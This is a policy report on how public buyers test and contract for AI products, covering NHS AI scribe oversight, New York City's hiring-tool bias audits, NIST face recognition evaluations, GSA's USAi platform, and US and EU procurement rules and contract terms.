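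The regulator received only five reports about scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a Health Service Journal article. They included incorrect information, problems saving files and concerns about consent. Experts told the journal that many providers didn't know about the reporting system or were too busy to use it, so a hospital shouldn't treat the small number of reports as a sign that scribes are safe. The July decision may reduce the number further.

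On 6 August 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to NHS patients, opened an investigation into hospitals' use of AI scribes. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, it did so because hospitals are adopting scribes faster than their safety is being established, and national work has concentrated on efficiency. The investigators will examine how scribes have harmed or could harm patients and who is accountable for their safety. They are focusing on acute hospital care for adults, so the results may be less useful to family doctors. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

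The same body had already concluded, in a May report on electronic prescribing systems, that national checks did not provide adequate oversight of whether products met digital safety standards (Bird & Bird, *AI Scribes in the NHS*, 2026). NHS England asks scribe suppliers and hospitals to follow the same standards.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, the first such requirement for commercial AI products anywhere in the world. Under Local Law 144, an employer may screen applicants with an automated tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

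The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 24 of 100 women (24%), the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a guideline known as the four-fifths rule. The city's law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

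The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless to the employer, but its ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that five months after the law took effect, 155 students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

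Employers have a lot of freedom in deciding whether the law applies to them. It applies if the software's score counts for more than any other factor or overrides a human decision. Two companies can therefore use the same product, and only the one that gives its score more weight needs an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a company gives the score, so Wright and colleagues could count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

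Employers with bad audit results also have a good reason not to publish them. Publishing a low ratio would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints among the reasons. 75% of the comptroller's test calls did not reach the right department.

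The comptroller's staff also repeated some of the city's checks. They identified 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found hardly any problems, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the finding is the comptroller's. The comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble detecting violations when employers didn't disclose that they used AI. The city relied largely on complaints, and applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

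### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, published by 31 organizations. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were no longer there.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier study by Wright and colleagues, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios. If each of 20 ratios has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one of them will be is about 56%. A vendor could therefore advertise the share of ratios above 0.8, and a critic could cite the share of audits with at least one ratio below it, without either being wrong.

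Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also screened 100 people of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall to 24 in 200 and the ratio to 0.4. If all of them were women and the tool advanced them, the selection rate for women would be about twice the rate for men.

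Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, which they acknowledge is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

The audit data also often came from outside the company. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Companies choose different cutoff scores and attract different applicants, so a tool could treat groups equally at one company and unequally at another. A vendor's audit may therefore not show how hiring software will treat a buyer's applicants, just as tests of a sepsis model at one hospital may not show how it will perform at another.

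When an employer has too few records, the auditor may use test data, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favor no group on average, so an audit that uses them will rarely find bias, even if the real tool is biased.

Auditors often couldn't examine the tool itself. Most employers rent their software from vendors, and the law places duties on employers but not vendors. According to Wright and colleagues, employers and their auditors typically can't see the vendor's training data or how the system works. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access and what evidence to collect. The rules also don't specify whether the audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring decision.

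In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the audit firm Eticas list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met while building software for these audits. Before signing the contract, a buyer that wants a better audit has to get the vendor to agree to provide data and access.

### When the vendor pays the assessor

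New York's law requires an auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result. But the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, and an auditor who reports bias may not get next year's contract.

The published audits are consistent with this concern. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The firm may have been lenient, or employers may have kept failed audits to themselves, and a buyer who sees only published audits can't tell which.

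Government programs can have the same weakness. US federal agencies rely on "independent" assessors to verify what cloud computing companies claim about their security. Dudley (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, a ProPublica article, that the companies pay these assessors. This arrangement is also common for security certificates, and it is practical because a vendor can pay for one assessment and show it to hundreds of customers. But it gives the assessor a reason to be less thorough, although the assessment may still be correct.

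Gerchick and colleagues propose several changes that would make weak audits easier to detect. Companies would have to send all their audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place. Each audit would use a standard format that includes the tool's version number and the dates of the data, and old audits would stay available. With those records, a researcher could see that an employer had skipped a year or that two companies had posted the same results.

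Under these changes, the vendor or employer would still choose the auditor. A stronger remedy would be for a public body to assign auditors, pay them from a fund that vendors contribute to, and have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the work. This would reduce auditors' incentive to please vendors and make careless work riskier for them.

A single buyer can apply part of this remedy by hiring the auditor directly, supplying test cases the vendor hasn't seen, and requiring the full report. That may be too expensive for one small city, but several could share the cost.

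### Audits of companies that develop AI models

From 2028, Illinois will require outside audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Several developers have also agreed to outside auditors under a voluntary accord with the White House.

An audit of this kind examines how well a developer manages the dangers of its models. Even if the developer does this well, a scribe built on one of those models could leave out a patient's allergy. The audit would not normally cover what the scribe's vendor has added to the model, so a hospital would still have to test the scribe itself.

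## Shared tests and purchasing rules

A hospital would have less to test if a trusted body ran a reference evaluation, testing every AI scribe once and publishing results that all buyers could use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs one for face recognition. NIST says the evaluation is meant to help government agencies and police decide where and how to use the technology.

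### How NIST tests face recognition

According to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*, a vendor adapts its facial recognition software to NIST's published interface, checks it with a validation package and submits it. Under an older test plan, NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, any organization in the world could enter for free. NIST runs the software on photos that developers can't access and publishes the results with the developers' names. The main dataset in one of its reports had 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

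Face recognition software does either verification or identification. In verification, it checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In identification, it searches a database for the person in a photo, as police do with an image from a crime scene. In either task, it can miss a true match or wrongly match two different people, which is called a false match. Vendors could make either error rate look good by moving the threshold for declaring a match, so NIST fixes one rate and measures the other. In one test in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each product's threshold to give one false match per 100,000 comparisons and counts the true matches the product misses.

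NIST also breaks down the errors by group. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes a test in which products search for 654,431 people in a database of about 350,000. One algorithm raised false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. Another kept every group's false alarm rate within three times the rate for East European women.

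Part of such a gap can come from the database, which held about 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women. If most false matches are between people of the same sex and region, that imbalance alone would produce a ratio of about 3.4, which could fully explain a threefold gap but not a 200-fold one.

The size of the database also affects the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a product compares a photo with each of N stored photos separately, and each comparison has a false match rate of f. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ. If f is one in a million, the chance is about 1% with 10,000 stored photos and 63% with a million. Some products search in other ways, so the formula doesn't apply to every product. NIST warns buyers not to apply the false-alarm rates from NIST's database to their own databases, although they can use those rates to compare products.

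NIST used to run its facial recognition tests every two to four years. In 2017 it began letting developers submit software at any time (Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches*, 2018), and each developer can now enter the main tests once every four months (NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016). The schedule depends on public money, and NIST suspended the tests during the US government shutdown in October 2025 (Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*). NIST resumed a related fingerprint test in 2025 after a 13-year gap (Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations*).

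Biometric Update reports that many public and private contracts expect or explicitly require NIST testing. Vendors also advertise good results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in most of the scenarios tested, and that its errors on a border-control task were more than 40% lower than in its 2025 entry. Because an algorithm can improve that much in about a year, and NIST calls the submitted algorithms prototypes, a buyer should ask whether the product contains the algorithm that earned the score, which NIST lists by name and submission date.

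### Why the same method is harder for scribes, chatbots and agents

Three conditions made NIST's test possible. Each comparison has a correct answer, because two photos either show the same person or don't. An international standard, ISO/IEC 19795, defines the error rates. The US government already held millions of photos of people whose identities it knew. Other products meet these conditions to different degrees.

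| Product | Is there one right answer? | Is there an agreed measure? | Could a public body build a large hidden dataset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Yes | Yes | Yes, from existing government photos |
| Lung cancer detection on X-rays | Usually, once later scans or diagnoses are known | Mostly | Yes, from hospitals' past images |
| AI scribe | No, several different notes can be acceptable | No | With difficulty, because consultations are private and experts must mark each note |
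| City chatbot | Only for one city at a time | No | Only if someone keeps updating the answers |
| AI agent | Often not, because many sequences of steps can work | No | Only with realistic copies of the software the agent operates |

The lack of an agreed measure is probably the biggest problem in testing AI scribes, because the error count depends heavily on how strictly reviewers judge the notes. A public body could solve this by choosing one definition of an error and applying it to every product. The counts would still depend on that definition, but buyers could compare the products fairly.

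Test cases for AI scribes and chatbots are also harder to keep secret. NIST runs face-recognition software on its own premises, but most scribes and chatbots run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor may be able to read the cases as they come in. The testing body would therefore need new cases for each round or a copy of the product isolated from the vendor.

X-ray software is a much better candidate for shared testing. The Sheffield comparison of seven lung cancer detectors was close to a reference evaluation, but nobody repeats it every few months as new versions come out.

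### Newer shared tests and platforms

In July 2026, NIST (2026) extended its hidden-data method to other kinds of AI through the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) program. An organization can submit a private dataset and a task, and NIST runs models from various developers on it. NIST will publish each model's name and score, along with the score's uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so the program has little to offer a hospital or council yet.

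NIST's testing could become more useful if buyers supply data. A group of housing offices, for example, could submit anonymized letters along with the facts a correct reply must contain. NIST would run the tests, which a small office would find difficult. But NIST chooses early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, so letters that need expert grading might have to wait. A test of the underlying models also would not cover anything a vendor had added to them.

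The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try several companies' models in one secure place. When GSA launched USAi in August 2025, it described the platform as a way to explore models before deciding what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to Bordoloi (2026).

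USAi was free at first. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). This could discourage the agencies with the smallest budgets, which may need the help most.

| Service | Who pays | Who can see the test cases | How often it runs | Use by buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face-recognition tests | The US government | NIST | Continuously, except during funding gaps | Many contracts expect or require a result |
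| AITE | NIST provides the infrastructure | NIST and the organization that supplied the data | Continuously since summer 2026 | Only one model had results at launch |
| USAi | The agencies that use it | The agency, for tests on its own work | Whenever an agency chooses | More than 25 agencies use the platform |

The number of agencies using USAi doesn't show how well they test, because one agency might run 200 of its own cases through four models while staff at another ask each model a few questions and pick a favorite. In March 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed to help GSA develop better evaluation methods. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes planned guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterward.

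In health care and law, the closest equivalents are the comparisons by Project AIR, the Veterans Health Administration and Vals AI. Their tasks were much closer to buyers' work than AITE's first three. However, vendors could withdraw from the Vals AI test, and the Veterans Health Administration could not disclose which results belonged to which scribe. A reference evaluation is much less useful to a buyer if it leaves out vendors with poor results or hides their names.

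Standards bodies are also working on how to run and report tests. ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, requires two summary figures for differences between groups in biometric tests, such as face recognition tests. Vendors who follow the standard therefore can't each choose the comparison that suits them best. One of the figures is the highest error rate of any group divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For groups with error rates of 1%, 1% and 8%, the geometric mean is 2%, so the figure is 4.

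General AI systems have no measure as settled as this. According to NIST, an international network of evaluation bodies has published key practices for measuring AI and a list of open questions.

### Whether a good shared score is enough

Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, argues that agencies shouldn't each have to test AI alone. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), he says that agencies run separate pilots and solve the same problems "over and over and over again", and that some trials last so long that newer AI makes the results irrelevant. GSA wants to handle purchasing and testing so that agency teams can start using the technology quickly.

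Small buyers have an even stronger case for relying on shared tests. Fewer than half of independent US hospitals report checking most of their predictive models on local data, and a family doctor's practice is unlikely to do better. If such buyers are told to test everything themselves, they may end up relying on the vendor's marketing. Shared tests can also reveal problems that no small buyer could measure. In 2019 NIST tested nearly 200 face-recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images and found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Ontario's face-verification service relied on a small vendor test that could not have reliably revealed such differences.

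Local testing is useful because even an excellent shared test can't include the buyer's own conditions. NIST points out that poor lighting can make face recognition miss people with dark skin, and that a camera not adjusted for height can make it miss very tall or short people. A NIST test of the software, however thorough, doesn't cover the camera at a particular entrance. Epic's sepsis model also performed differently across health systems.

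NIST accepts both arguments. In its answers to questions about AITE, it says that testing on data like the buyer's own is essential but difficult, and requires a lot of infrastructure. It also tells readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks.

A buyer can use a shared test to choose a product and a small local test to look for a large drop in performance. For example, if a chatbot fails 5% of the questions in a shared test, a council could try 60 of its own questions and decide in advance to investigate if seven or more answers are wrong.

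| True failure rate on the council's questions | Chance of seven or more failures in 60 |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the shared test | 3% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 20% | 97% |

The council would almost certainly notice if the chatbot failed four times as often on the council's own questions, but would probably not notice if it failed twice as often. Sixty questions take perhaps a day or two to prepare and mark, which is realistic for many small buyers. Without the shared test, the council would need far more questions to choose between several similar products.

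### What US rules require

In a 2025 purchasing memo, the White House Office of Management and Budget asks federal agencies to test AI products before and after buying them. The memo applies to contracts for which agencies requested bids on or after September 30, 2025. It exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, though a word processor bought mainly for its AI probably isn't exempt. Staff get many AI features through software they already have, so the exemption could cover a lot of everyday use.

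The rules are stricter for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's health, housing or civil rights. For these systems, a companion memo requires testing before deployment and public reporting of any waivers, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House shifts AI policy direction*.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies buying language models to request an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. Requesting the results of bias tests and benchmarks is optional, so an agency can meet the minimum without anyone testing the model on the agency's own work. The memo also directs agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, which makes it easier to end a contract if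 the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

In autumn 2026 GSA added a standard clause for AI contracts, which became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes its main terms. The government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time. Contractors have seven calendar days to report a material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. The clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, including some that the 2025 memo leaves out.

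The right to run tests and stop using the product is valuable, but the notice term only requires the vendor to report changes that make the product worse. A vendor that doesn't test its updates may not notice such changes. Staff could also send hundreds of faulty letters within the seven days. Agencies would be safer with advance notice of every new version.

The clause also lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of EFF told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. So two officials could easily give opposite scores to the same answer. McSherry supports testing for bias but worries that officials could use the phrase to reject companies over content they dislike.

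### What the industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft of its AI clause, many of them about products that combine several companies' work, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything those models do. Nvidia objected that some duties would fall on publishers of open models who never handle government data. A contractors' coalition warned that the clause could discourage its members from using AI at all.

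Palantir's objection is partly right. A company that resells a model can't see how the developer trained it and can't promise that it will always be neutral. But the company can test its finished product, report the error rate, and tell customers when it switches models. If neither the reseller nor the developer has to do this, the agency has nobody to hold responsible when the product fails.

GSA's final version of the clause similarly gives subcontractors duties only if they handle government data. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use its "best efforts" to vet the AI companies it works with. GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the result a significant improvement, though some industry groups still have concerns.

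### What EU law requires of organizations that use AI

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the organizations that use an AI system. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets public benefits. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. Public bodies must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using most high-risk systems.

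The Act puts the main duty to test accuracy on the provider and does not require a deployer to measure the error rate on its own cases before buying. An EU council could therefore comply without having tried the product on its own files, but the council's monitoring would be much more useful if it had measured performance at the start.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A contract signed now could easily still be running on those dates, so it should require the vendor to provide the logs and instructions the buyer will need.

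### Contract terms that give a test force

Buyers in US states and cities, which the federal rules don't bind, depend mostly on their contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a rough method, since one good clause about testing can matter more than many pages of boilerplate. Some of these contracts last a decade or more, so a buyer who leaves out that clause may have no right to test for years.

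The contract first needs an acceptance threshold, which the product must meet before the buyer pays in full. The housing office could require that the product make no more than 10 serious failures on 200 letters that the office chooses and the vendor hasn't seen. A product that seriously fails on 3% of such letters in the long run would pass about 96% of the time, and one that fails on 8% would pass about 7% of the time. The contract also has to define a serious failure and say who decides disputed cases, or the vendor can argue about the result afterward.

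A second term should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, its instructions or its safety settings, early enough for the office to rerun the test. Where possible, the office should also be able to stay on the old version until the new one passes. Some vendors can't promise this because they depend on another company's model, though several model providers let customers stay on a fixed version.

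The office also needs the right to retest the system at any time, and enough access to do so. The Regulatory Review's *A Risk-Based Approach to AI Procurement* recommends telling vendors about testing and audits early, so that they can't later refuse on intellectual-property grounds. It also suggests matching the amount of testing to the risk. A tool that suggests meeting times might need one check a year, while a tool that drafts eviction letters might need one every month.

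The right to retest should include the right to share the results. Otherwise, other buyers can't use them to learn which products to avoid, which was the problem with the Veterans Health Administration's test of AI scribes. If 20 councils each tested a chatbot on 60 questions and shared their results, they would have 1,200 cases, though they would need a common definition of an error to combine the scores.

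A failed test has little effect if the buyer can't get out of the contract. The contract should let the buyer suspend the product immediately and end the agreement if the vendor doesn't fix the problem by a set date. It should also guarantee the return of the buyer's data in a usable form. Even then, costs can keep a buyer from dropping a poor product. GSA's clause caps what a contractor owes for shutting down a system at 25% of the value of the affected order, even when the government ends the contract because the contractor failed. An agency that has built its work around the system may have to pay any costs above that cap.

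A small office may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large vendor, but it can often join a cooperative agreement, in which one state negotiates a contract that other states and local governments can use. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same terms. If the first state doesn't negotiate a right to retest, every city that joins later will lack it too.
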